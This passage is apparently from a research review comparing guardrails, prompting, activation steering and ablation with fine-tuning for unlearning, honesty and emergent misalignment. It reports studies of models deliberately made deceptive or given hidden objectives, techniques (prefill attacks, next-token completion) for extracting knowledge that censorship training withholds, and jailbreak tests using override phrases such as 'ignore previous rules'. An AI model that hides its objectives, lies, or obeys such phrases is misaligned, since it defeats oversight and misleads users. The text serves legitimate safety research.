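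Thaker and colleagues reply that someone who uses a model through an interface never has a retrained copy to compare it with. Such a user sees only outputs, and a guardrail can change those as well as fine-tuning can. They also argue that unlearning is pointless if an earlier version of the weights is already public, because anyone can still use it. On their argument, unlearning could only help with models whose weights have stayed private, and people normally use those through an interface.

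They also question how much knowledge fine-tuning removes. Weijia Shi and colleagues showed that Eldan and Russinovich's models, which were fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, could still be made to produce information about the books. If fine-tuning only makes knowledge harder to reach, it differs from prompting and filtering only in degree.

The reply works well for privacy. If a person asks a company to delete their data from a private model, a filter can protect them from other users that same day. It works less well for hazardous knowledge in a model about to be released openly for the first time. There is no earlier copy to go back to, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. Thaker and colleagues suggest that application developers would have good reasons to switch to a safer model when one comes out, such as protecting their users and avoiding liability. But WMDP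 is concerned with people who are trying to get the dangerous information, and they would have no such reasons. For an open release, a guardrail can't replace removal, even if current removal methods are poor.

Guardrails also have practical limits. The list of forbidden topics grows with every request, and the untuned Llama filter was already unusable with ten names. Thaker and colleagues did not test jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's restrictions), but expected prompts to be more vulnerable to them than fine-tuning. However, they found that fine-tuned models tended to invent answers about topics they were meant to forget, while prompted models more often refused. An invented answer about a real person could do more harm than a refusal. They suggest putting a guardrail in place immediately, then using the prompted model's answers as training data for a later fine-tune.

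### What later work did with the baselines

Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, took up the problem of the growing list. In their setting, requests to forget arrive one after another for as long as the model is in use. Fine-tuning for each one is expensive, and later rounds can bring back what earlier rounds had suppressed. ICCU, or In-Context Continual Unlearning, leaves the weights alone and works as an elaborate filter:

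1. An embedding model turns each example in the forget request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A standard clustering method groups the examples by topic and records the centre of each group.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a one-sentence rule describing what to refuse. The system keeps the rules and the centres and discards the examples.
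4. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the question is from the nearest centres. If it is far away, the model answers normally.
5. If it is close, a language model reads the rules for the nearest groups and decides whether to refuse.

New requests add rules without touching the old ones, and an operator can reverse a request by deleting its rules.

Pan and Wang used two of Thaker and colleagues' guardrails as baselines, the yes-or-no filter and the trained classifier. On WMDP with Llama-3-8B, the share of questions that each system refused was as follows:

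| Filter | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no filter | 39.5% | 63.7% | 32.8% | 14.5% |
| ICCU | 96.8% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.1% |
| ICCU, distance check only | 98.8% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 5.0% |
| ICCU, rules only | 97.8% | 98.6% | 93.9% | 27.4% |

ICCU easily beats the older filter, but the third row, which uses only the distance to a few stored points, may be the more useful baseline. This simpler version refuses slightly more of the hazardous questions than the full system and takes 25 to 53 milliseconds for each, instead of 116 to 204. The rules that the full system adds mainly reduce wrongful refusals, from 5.0% to 3.1%.

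The comparison also favours ICCU in one respect. Its stored points appear to come from the benchmark's own questions, including all 1,273 on biology, and the refusal rates are for the same sets of questions. The yes-or-no filter had only a description of the topic. Storing the test questions is fair when a request lists exactly what a model should forget, as in TOFU. But WMDP is meant to represent a much larger body of dangerous knowledge, and recognising its questions is easier than recognising that knowledge.

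On TOFU, the trained classifier refused every question about the forgotten authors, and ICCU refused between 92.5% and 97.5%. Both wrongly refused fewer than 10% of the other questions. When Pan and Wang translated the questions, the classifier's refusal rate at the 1% setting fell to 80% in French, 32.5% in Portuguese and 20% in Russian, while ICCU's stayed at 95% or above. They credit this to ICCU's multilingual embedding model. A classifier trained on the same embeddings might have done just as well, so the result does not show that the rules or the clustering are needed. They also did not test keyword search, which needs the least compute of the original filters and did best on TOFU at the 1% setting.

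Pan and Wang went beyond the original study by testing two simple jailbreaks on TOFU, an instruction to take on an unrestricted persona and an instruction to ignore previous rules. ICCU still refused at least 94% of the questions about forgotten authors. Both attacks add fixed text around the question without changing its meaning, so they are a mild test for a filter that relies on meaning.

ICCU preserved general knowledge much better than fine-tuning did. Pan and Wang used five fine-tuning methods to remove knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, in turn, from Qwen3-14B. The model's accuracy on MMLU started at 74.7%. It fell to 23.9% with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, to 59.9% with RMU, and to 61.9% with O³, a method designed for repeated requests. With ICCU, it fell only to 73.1%. On the biology questions, O³ reduced accuracy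 from 79.6% to 25.6%, and ICCU reduced it to 27.1%.

Some of the fine-tuning results are so bad that they raise doubts about the settings. RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by about one point in the figures Thaker and colleagues reported, but here it took Llama-3-8B from 60.6% to 26.4%, which is close to guessing. Repeated rounds may be that destructive, or the method may have needed a gentler setting on this model. The advice to use a strong baseline also applies to papers that propose guardrails, which have to run fine-tuning with suitable settings.

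The accuracy figures also show that the scoring has changed little. ICCU refused 96% of the biology questions, so if refusals counted as wrong answers, its accuracy could have been at most 4%. The reported 27.1% almost exactly matches treating each refusal as a random guess: 0.96 × 25% + 0.04 × 79.6% = 27.2%. The other subjects fit the same rule to within half a point. This rule gives a model that refuses to answer the same score as one that has forgotten the answers.

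Thaker and colleagues asked in 2024 for measures that could tell guardrails from fine-tuning. Two years later, Pan and Wang still judged both kinds of method by their outputs. They acknowledge that ICCU leaves the knowledge in the weights, but say that fine-tuning often does too, since further training can bring the knowledge back. A relearning test would distinguish the methods, because it trains the weights directly and a filter outside the model does nothing to prevent that.

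### Getting a model to tell the truth

Honesty research has the reverse problem, because the model withholds knowledge that its operator wants. In November 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation of honesty techniques on 32 "model organisms", which are models deliberately made dishonest so that researchers can study the fault. The best single technique was fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to the tests, in which a prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly anyway. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Combining the fine-tuning with certain prompts raised it to 65%.

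The 65% figure therefore comes from both training and a guardrail. Fine-tuning accounts for 25 percentage points of the gain, and the prompts for another 13. Those 13 points are what the prompts added to a model that already had honesty training, and they might add more or less to a model without it. Prompts alone must have done less well than fine-tuning, which was the best single technique.

The same digest describes a case where training achieved something that prompts did not. *Spilling the Beans*, a paper from University College London and Google DeepMind, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 770 examples of admitting mistakes in simple questions and answers. The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective and questioned it. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The untrained model revealed nothing, even under a prefill attack, in which the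 researchers wrote the opening words of its answer. However, the training affected only what the model said under questioning, and the model still pursued the hidden objective.

The faults in model organisms are artificial and may be unusually easy to remove, which weakens results based on them. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that fine-tuning may erase the deceptive behaviour that researchers planted. The model then looks more honest only because the method has undone the previous round of training. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, point out that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model that has come to believe a false statement can't be made more honest about it.

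Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, use models that were already trained to censor information, instead of training models to lie for the experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain the knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions and selected 100 that Qwen3-32B answered especially inaccurately. They used 90 of these as the test and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention, taking them from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and having another model verify them. They then tested a range of techniques on two Qwen3 models, using the other ten questions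 to choose the settings for each technique.

Three techniques were the most reliable:

- **Few-shot prompting.** The researchers put 16 questions from TruthfulQA into the prompt, together with correct answers that the same model had given earlier. None of them concerned the censored subjects.
- **Next-token completion.** They removed the special formatting that marks a conversation and gave the model a document to continue. In the document, a "Chinese AI" gives the official line and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply.
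- **Honesty fine-tuning.** They trained the model on general examples of honesty, again with no censored subjects among them.

Fine-tuning had the largest single effect. When the researchers pooled ten answers to each question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts with no technique applied and 73% after honesty fine-tuning, far more than with any other technique. Fine-tuning also helped the larger Qwen3-32B, but it did not stand out from the other techniques as it had on the smaller model. A plain instruction to be honest was less dependable than the 16 examples, and its effect varied a good deal between the two models. No technique removed all the false answers.

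The researchers tested only the two prompting techniques on much bigger models, because steering or fine-tuning them would have taken too much hardware. DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all initially scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, and both techniques raised their scores substantially. It is unknown whether fine-tuning would have done better on these models. The prompts needed little adaptation. Next-token completion used the same document as on Qwen3-32B, and few-shot prompting needed only a new set of TruthfulQA answers from each model.

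The control experiments make the success of fine-tuning harder to interpret. Including ordinary chat examples unrelated to truthfulness in the prompt made the answers noticeably more honest, and so did fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and responses. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best techniques work by weakening the model's ability to hide information rather than by encouraging honesty. Fine-tuning on honesty data still did better than fine-tuning on Alpaca, so the content of the data contributed something.

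A later experiment on the same 90 questions supports the same conclusion. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes fine-tuning models on an unrelated task, guessing an author's gender, with either true or false final answers. The training changed how the models answered the questions about China, but the change was the same whether the final answers in training were true or false. An honesty fine-tune therefore needs two baselines, a prompt and an equally long fine-tune on data unrelated to honesty.

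Large companies use censorship training to try to make a model withhold knowledge by changing its weights, but 16 unrelated questions in the prompt undid much of its effect. This supports Thaker and colleagues' doubts about fine-tuning as an unlearning method, although the developers may only have wanted the model to avoid the subject, without removing the knowledge.

Prompting is even harder to beat for catching lies after the model has told them. In Anthropic's evaluation, the simplest detection method was to ask the model whether its own statement was true. This scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of lies from truthful statements. Using an honesty-tuned model as the judge raised the score only to 0.88. Casademunt and colleagues found that the censored models could classify their own answers almost as accurately as an uncensored model, as long as the prompt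 presented the answer as someone else's. Honesty fine-tuning improved accuracy slightly for the smaller model and not at all for the larger one.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned models to detect lies, using lies that open models had produced. On kinds of lies that were not in the training data, these detectors barely beat prompted models, and larger prompted models often beat them.

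## Adding a vector to the activations

A prompt changes a model's activations indirectly, by changing the text that the model reads. Steering changes them directly. At a chosen layer, the software replaces each token's activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the vector for a trait and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.

Suppose a layer has only three activations per token, and the vector for "evil" is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. A token in a malicious answer has the activations h = (2, −1, 3). Its position along the direction is the sum of the products of matching entries: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Adding αv with α = −2 changes the activations to (0.8, −1, 1.4) and lowers the position along the direction by 2, to 1.6.

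Adding a fixed vector shifts every token's activation by the same amount, even when the trait is absent, and this causes much of the damage from steering. For example, a token in a harmless recipe might start at 0.1 along the trait direction. The same edit would move it to −1.9, which may be outside the range the model produces on ordinary text.

### Layers, tokens and strength

The formula doesn't specify which layers and tokens to steer, and the edit can succeed or fail depending on these choices. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt with instructions to deflect questions about a mistake it had made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. A judge model scored its honesty at 24 out of 100, compared with 93 when the prompt asked for a truthful report.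 The researchers then added an honesty vector at layer 26 of 80. The score rose to 75 when they steered every token, including the prompt's, but only to 38 when they steered just the answer. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to write. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the best layer was 32 of 64, so the search for the best layer has to be repeated for each new model.

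Papers measure the strength of the added vector in different units, so a strength copied from one paper can be far too weak or far too strong in another. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that a strength of 1 equals the distance between the average honest answer and the average dishonest one, and they used a strength of 4 in the test above. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds a vector whose length is 0.4 times the median length of the model's activations.

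Once someone has found the settings, steering adds almost no running time. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.6 milliseconds per token with a fixed vector and 60.9 without, and attributed the difference to noise.

### Subtracting the vector afterwards or adding it during training

Inference-time steering and preventative steering use the same formula with opposite signs. A simplified example with a single direction shows why adding a bad trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning it. Suppose the original model's activations are at 1 on the "evil" direction, and the bad answers in the training set are most probable when the activations are at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss by changing the weights until the activations reach 5. Inference-time steering can then subtract 4 to return them to 1, but the weights still produce the trait, and the subtraction applies to everything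 the model writes.

Preventative steering adds 4 while the model trains. The activations are at 5 from the start, so moving the weights towards the trait would no longer lower the loss. The developer removes the vector at the end, and the model returns to 1. In this simplified picture, the change that the weights learn is the target minus the starting position minus the added push:

| Vector during fine-tuning | Position at the start of training | Change learned by the weights | Position once the vector is gone |
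|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| +4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| +6 | 7 | −2 | −1 |
| −4 | −3 | +8 | 9 |

Researchers have since been able to check the predictions in the last two rows. Adding too large a vector should leave the model with less of the trait than it had originally, and adding one in the wrong direction should leave it with more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

Real fine-tuning is more complicated because each layer of a model has thousands of directions, and the vector removes the training pressure to move along only one of them. If training can fit the bad answers in another way, the model may still learn the trait.

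### Persona vectors and new facts

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in their 2025 paper on persona vectors and compared it with inference-time steering. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that displayed one of three traits (evil, sycophancy or hallucination) or on answers with mistakes in subjects such as medicine. Both forms of steering reduced the traits. Inference-time steering lowered accuracy on MMLU as the strength increased, while preventative steering largely preserved it. When the training data was written to produce a trait, preventative steering at a single layer did not always stop it, but steering at all layers brought the trait close to its original level.

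This comparison has the right structure because both methods use the same vector and data. But MMLU only tests knowledge from before the fine-tune, not whether the model still learned what the fine-tune was supposed to teach.

In a September 2025 follow-up, the team tested this with a harmless task. They collected 1,000 facts about events after Qwen2.5-7B's training data ended and rewrote each as 20 short conversations. Fine-tuning on these taught the model the facts but also made it hallucinate more. The team's explanation is that a true fact the model has never seen looks much like an invented one, so the model learns to state things it has no grounds for. They then applied both forms of steering to all layers at a range of strengths, and compared them at the strength that returned hallucination to its original score of about 20 out of 100.

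| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination score | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 20 | About 6% | Original level |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | Raised | 93% | Not the point of comparison |
| Inference-time steering, strength 2.0 | About 20 | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Preventative steering, strength 1.25 | About 20 | 79% | Largely preserved |

Of the 87 percentage points of new knowledge that fine-tuning had added, inference-time steering kept 31 and preventative steering kept 73. This is good evidence for the training-time method, because the two methods were matched on the trait and the narrow task was one a developer would want. The result also fits the explanation above. If new facts and inventions lie in the same direction, subtracting that direction from a finished model suppresses both.

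The steering baseline could have been stronger, though. The team subtracted the vector from the activations at every layer for every answer, and subtracting it at a single well-chosen layer might have done less harm. The result also comes from one small model and 20 questions about hallucination, with ten answers to each.

The same follow-up tested preventative steering while fine-tuning on two datasets that did not make the traits worse, one of correct medical answers and one of answers the model had written itself. With the vector added, the evil score stayed at zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The "+6" row of the table predicts this drop below the original levels. MMLU hardly changed. Whether the drop is an improvement depends on what else changed, and preventative steering can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

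### What preventative steering costs

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* gives an independent test of preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers added an "evil" vector while training on four sets of subtly harmful answers. They measured misalignment on general questions, and also how often the model still gave harmful answers in the field of its training data. The figures are percentages of answers:

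| Training data | General, no defence | General, with vector | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 51.60 | 51.28 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 1.00 | 22.73 | 3.93 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 0.17 | 51.73 | 29.67 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 1.75 | 16.83 | 6.17 |

General misalignment fell by 96.6% on average, and the answers became more coherent. But only the model trained on insecure code kept its narrow behaviour, while the legal model kept about a sixth of its own. Each figure comes from a single run, although the differences are too large for that to matter much.

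This would be a failure for a company that wants customers to be able to train any behaviour they like, but welcome to one with contaminated data. The paper's harmless tasks better show how much the vector impairs learning, and it did little damage there. A model learning to answer questions in Faroese scored 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without it. Models also learned arithmetic with swapped operators about as well with the vector as without it. So preventative steering seems to interfere most with learning when the material resembles the trait, as bad legal advice resembles "evil" and new facts resemble hallucination.

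Reinforcement learning was an exception. Ordinary reinforcement learning on school maths problems raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the vector added during training, accuracy ended at 66.0% at strength 1 and fell to 38.3% at strength 5. This may be because the model learns from its own attempts, and the vector made those attempts worse, but the experiment was small and did not test this explanation. Steering only at inference time would avoid this problem because it does not affect training.

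### Pushing the wrong way

Subtracting an evil vector from a model's activations during training can make the model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tried this on Qwen2.5-7B while training all its weights on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers to general questions was 24.2% without steering and 49.7% with the vector subtracted during training. Both figures are averages over three training runs, and the increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in every run. In the first run, the rate rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at strength 2 and to 51.2% at strength 4.

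Random vectors of the same length gave between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the model got worse because of this particular direction, not merely because its activations were disturbed. Drake and Eberstadt explain that subtracting the vector adds to the pressure to learn the trait, and the training overcompensates. The result of subtracting it, in the "−4" row of the table, strongly supports the idea that preventative steering works by compensation.

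They also added a vector that pushed a model towards the misaligned persona while training it on insecure code, and the model became no more misaligned than with a random vector. They conclude that broad misalignment depends on the structure of the weight change, not only on movement along one line. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the compensation account predicts the same result, since adding the vector leaves the weights with less to learn. Their stronger evidence is from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the medical data, in which they kept only part of the weight change. Misalignment returned gradually as they kept more of it, so the behaviour was not confined to one or two directions.

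The fine-tuning method also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, low-rank (LoRA) fine-tuning led to 3.4% misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning on the same data led to 0.3%. The fully fine-tuned model would therefore be a poor test bed for any defence.

### Penalising the direction instead

BLOCK-EM, the method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, uses steering only to choose which internal features to penalise during training. The researchers first take the 250 features that rise most when the model becomes misaligned and the 250 that fall most. They steer with each feature at a fixed strength and keep the 40 most effective from each group. They then vary the strength for each remaining feature and record how much misalignment it can cause or repair with no more than 10% incoherent answers. The best 20 go into the penalty,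 which is the sum of the squares of each feature's move in the harmful direction, weighted by λ in the loss. If a feature that rises with misalignment is 2.0 in the original model and 2.5 in the new one, it adds 0.25 to the sum. If it drops to 1.7, it adds nothing, because the penalty ignores moves in the safe direction.

The main experiments fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to 29 general questions were misaligned. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21% with very little incoherence. Raising λ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Much of that incoherence came from the layers above the penalty, which could still adapt around it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and coherence stayed close to normal.

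The main result uses the 20 features found with financial data to protect models trained on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. At a λ of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and adherence to the narrow task fell by 4.14%. This last figure is relative, so a model that gave bad advice 80% of the time would still give it about 77% of the time. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, helped only partly. A larger set of 42 features did better, but the paper inconsistently reports misalignment reductions between 95% and 98% and gains in narrow-task adherence of either 25% or 40%.

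### A test that steering can hardly win

BLOCK-EM beat inference-time steering, among other methods, in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison. They show the size of its lead over steering only in a graph.

The scoring counts sound advice on the narrow task as a failure. A steering vector that made the misaligned model give good answers on every subject would therefore score a 100% reduction in misalignment and a 100% loss of adherence. A fixed vector acts on every question alike, so it can't exempt investment questions. A training method can make that exception because the training data keeps teaching the model to give bad answers on that subject while the penalty discourages the general features.

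The result therefore shows that BLOCK-EM separates narrow from broad behaviour better than a fixed vector can, but not that steering leaves more general misalignment behind. A developer who needed that separation could get some of it with little effort by running a topic filter on each question and switching off the steering for financial ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this.

The conclusion may still hold when the narrow task is worth learning. In the fact-learning experiment, which had such a task, inference-time steering also performed much worse than a training-time method. But that method was preventative steering, and no one has run the same test on BLOCK-EM.

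A strong steering baseline should use the features that best repair misalignment, whether or not they can also cause it. Requiring both abilities makes sense for a training penalty, which has to prevent misalignment, but a post-hoc edit only has to repair it. Among the features whose activity drops as misalignment appears, OpenAI found several that could realign a misaligned model. Many of the best of these could do little to make a healthy model misbehave, so a search that requires both abilities could rank them low or miss them.

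### Misalignment returns with longer training

BLOCK-EM's results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually returned, even with large penalties. After two passes with a λ of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, not far below the 40% of an unprotected model after one pass.

The penalty itself stayed near zero the whole time, which means that the 20 features never became active again. The model had found another way to the same behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

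- **The features changed their meaning.** They think this unlikely, because the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well.
- **The later layers worked around the penalty.** Freezing those layers did not prevent the return, so it does not depend on them.
- **The 20 features covered only part of the problem.** A new search in the misaligned model found 20 more features at the same layer that could still control the behaviour, with about 60% of the effect of the first set. Penalising a larger set of 100 features kept misalignment lower throughout, but did not remove it.

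The third explanation has the most support. It also exposes a weakness of fixing the list of features before training starts, since training can then take a route that is not on the list. A post-hoc edit has an advantage here because a developer can compute it from the finished model, whatever route the training took.

One of their diagnostic experiments was a post-hoc edit of this kind. They ran the original model alongside the misaligned one and, for each token of the answer, replaced the misaligned model's activations at layer 20 with the original's. Misaligned answers, which the training-time penalty had failed to stop, fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherence and 2% refusals. The edit takes much more compute than adding a vector because it requires running a large part of a second model for every token. They tested it only on the general questions, and it may well have removed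 the narrow task too.

### A stronger form of steering

Adding a fixed vector is the simplest kind of steering, and Herbster and colleagues show how much a better method can achieve. They built their honesty vector from 50 scenarios, each with an honest and a dishonest answer written by the model itself, by training a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of answer. The classifier's weights give the steering direction, and its decision boundary separates honest tokens from dishonest ones. Two new methods steer only the tokens on the dishonest side. The first moves each of them to a fixed target on the honest side. The second reflects them across the boundary, so tokens farther from it move farther.

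For example, put the boundary at 0, with honest tokens above it. The fixed vector adds 4, the target is 5, and the reflection is exact:

| Token's position | Fixed vector | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (clearly dishonest) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| −0.5 (close to the boundary) | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (honest) | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers used much stronger settings than these, but the pattern is the same. They tested all three methods on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure to lie:

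| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty on MASK | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | 77.1% | About 69% |
| Move to target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Reflect | 75.5% | 78.9% |

All three methods made the model much more honest. The method with the highest honesty score also lowered the MMLU score the most. In Llama, tokens from ordinary questions fall near the honesty boundary or on the wrong side of it, so moving them to the target is a large and unnecessary change. Judges preferred the resulting model's everyday answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time. Reflection scores a few points lower on honesty than the top method but loses only about three points on MMLU, so it is the more useful baseline.

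The same caution applies to a result from Among Us, a game in which some players must lie to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered the two liars towards honesty, the other side's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. They attribute the gains to honesty and say that neither method measurably harmed capability, but their MMLU figures contradict the capability claim for the target method. Some of the extra wins with that method may therefore come from liars who played worse, which makes the 80% from reflection more trustworthy.

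A third test shows how much steering depends on the quality of the vector. In AuditBench, an investigating model tries to discover a behaviour that another model has been trained to hide. The investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases with no steering, 35% to 39% with the honesty vector that came with the benchmark, and 83% to 91% with the new vector and methods. Anyone who had tried only the benchmark's vector would have concluded that steering didn't help. The published comparisons don't rule out the possibility that the steering baselines beaten by BLOCK-EM and preventative steering were similarly weak.

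Herbster and colleagues did not compare steering with any training-time method. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning did better, including Anthropic's study of honesty techniques, and attribute steering's poor results there to weak vectors and badly chosen layers. Their vector cut dishonest answers on MASK by about 60%, compared with the 15% they quote from the Anthropic study. That supports their explanation, but both figures are for steering. To find out whether steering or fine-tuning is better, someone would have to fine-tune the same Llama model for honesty and test it on the same questions.

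The closest they came to a safety fine-tune was a test on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty vector computed from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's honesty to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with reflection, well above the original level. But misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, still more than half the rate before steering. An honesty vector is not designed to stop a model from openly giving dangerous advice, and a vector computed from the misaligned answers themselves might have reduced them more.

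## Removing a direction from the activations

Whereas steering shifts every token equally, ablation removes only what a token already has along the trait's direction. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the software replaces each token's activations h with

h′ = h − (h·d)d

where h·d is the token's position along d. Suppose a layer has two activations per token and d = (0.6, 0.8). The table compares ablation with steering at a strength of −7, which adds (−4.2, −5.6) to every token:

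| Activations | Position along d | After ablation | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | (−0.2, −8.6) |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | (−3.2, −7.6) |

Ablation and steering give the same result for the first token. The second token has no component along d, so ablation doesn't change it, while steering moves it far from where it started. The third token starts at −1, on the side away from the trait, and ablation moves it towards the trait, to 0. Ablation has no strength to tune, but it sets every token's component along d to 0, so later layers can't use that direction to tell tokens apart.

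To remove several directions at once, a researcher puts k orthogonal unit vectors in the columns of a matrix Q. The formula becomes h′ = h − QQᵀh, which subtracts the component along each column. Later layers can still add these components back into the running sum, so removing them at a few layers is weaker than removing them at every layer.

During training, the formula also changes the backward pass, which computes the weight updates. No training signal passes through the removed directions, so training doesn't push earlier layers to write along them. Ablating a finished model can't have this effect.

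### Concept ablation fine-tuning

kh4dien and colleagues built a training method on this operation. Besides the principal component analysis described earlier, they find directions with a sparse autoencoder, and in both cases a person picks out the unwanted concepts. Neither way requires examples of the misaligned answers that the researchers want to prevent. They use only the training data, or the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts.

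The tests used two models trained to write insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. With directions from principal component analysis, the rate of misaligned answers fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen and 6 in Mistral, though the summary that gives these figures also gives a tenfold reduction. Both models could still write insecure code. They were also much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples that wrote insecure code at the same rate, so the method does more than slow down learning.

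Human interpretation of the directions seems to be essential. Removing directions that the researchers had interpreted reduced misalignment more than removing random directions or the largest ones. Nadaf describes the result for the largest components differently, saying that removing them without interpretation eliminated the misalignment but also destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task.

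Concept ablation also worked on some multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue in every training example. When the researchers reversed the cue in the test, ordinary fine-tuning scored near 0% in some cases and concept ablation near 100%. Concept ablation failed on a task that required telling subject-verb agreement from pronoun use, because the researchers could not find separate features for the two.

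There may be easier ways to prevent emergent misalignment than concept ablation. kh4dien and colleagues propose ablation for cases where a developer can't add examples of good behaviour to the training data, and say that such examples are probably more effective where they can be added. Nadaf notes their finding that 100 benign examples worked as well as ablation.

In their summary, they don't report testing the same ablation on the finished model, but the discussion below it is relevant to what such a test would find. A commenter objected that zero is an arbitrary value for the activations. If ordinary activations lie on the side away from misalignment, like the third token in the table, setting them to zero pushes the model towards misalignment. Ablation during training would then be a form of preventative steering.

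kh4dien and colleagues replied with an experiment that separated the two effects of the method. In one version, they removed the component from the activations but let the training signal through. This worked nearly as well as the full method on one of the two models and not at all on the other. They also tried blocking only the training signal. That recovered most of the benefit on the model where the first version had failed, but did not work on the other one.

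These results suggest that post-hoc ablation might fail on both models, for different reasons. On one, most of the benefit came from blocking the training signal, which is impossible once training is over. On the other, a follow-up test with steering vectors suggested that the ablation had pushed the model towards misalignment during training, so the same ablation could make a finished model more misaligned. One of the researchers said they had not directly checked the direction of this push by steering the model at inference.

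### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf removed the same subspace both during and after training, which makes his paper the most direct test of whether timing matters. He extracted the subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. It has up to four directions at each of three layers (18, 24 and 30 of 48), where the activations have 5,120 dimensions.

For the training-time test, he fine-tuned the model to be a reckless financial adviser while removing the subspace from the activations at every token on every forward pass. He switched the removal off before testing, so the results reflect only what the weights had learned.

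| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | Narrow-task adherence |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed | 27.5% | 0.894 |

Each row pools 2,100 answers from three training runs. The misalignment rate was also 0.0% when Nadaf trained on reckless sports advice, compared with 25.9% without the removal. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction associated with the model's normal assistant character, but removing the overlap first made no difference. After a second pass through the data, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% for an undefended model. Under BLOCK-EM's penalty, by contrast, misalignment returned with longer training.

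The random control is weaker than it looks because four random directions out of 5,120 contain less than 0.1% of the activations' squared length on average, while the persona subspace contains much more. Removing any subspace that the model uses heavily might therefore have had a large effect. Nadaf did not test a control subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace, and he drew only one random subspace.

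He also tried stopping the weight updates from writing along the persona subspace, without editing the activations. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for a matching run without this restriction. So the weight updates could produce the misalignment without writing directly along these directions.

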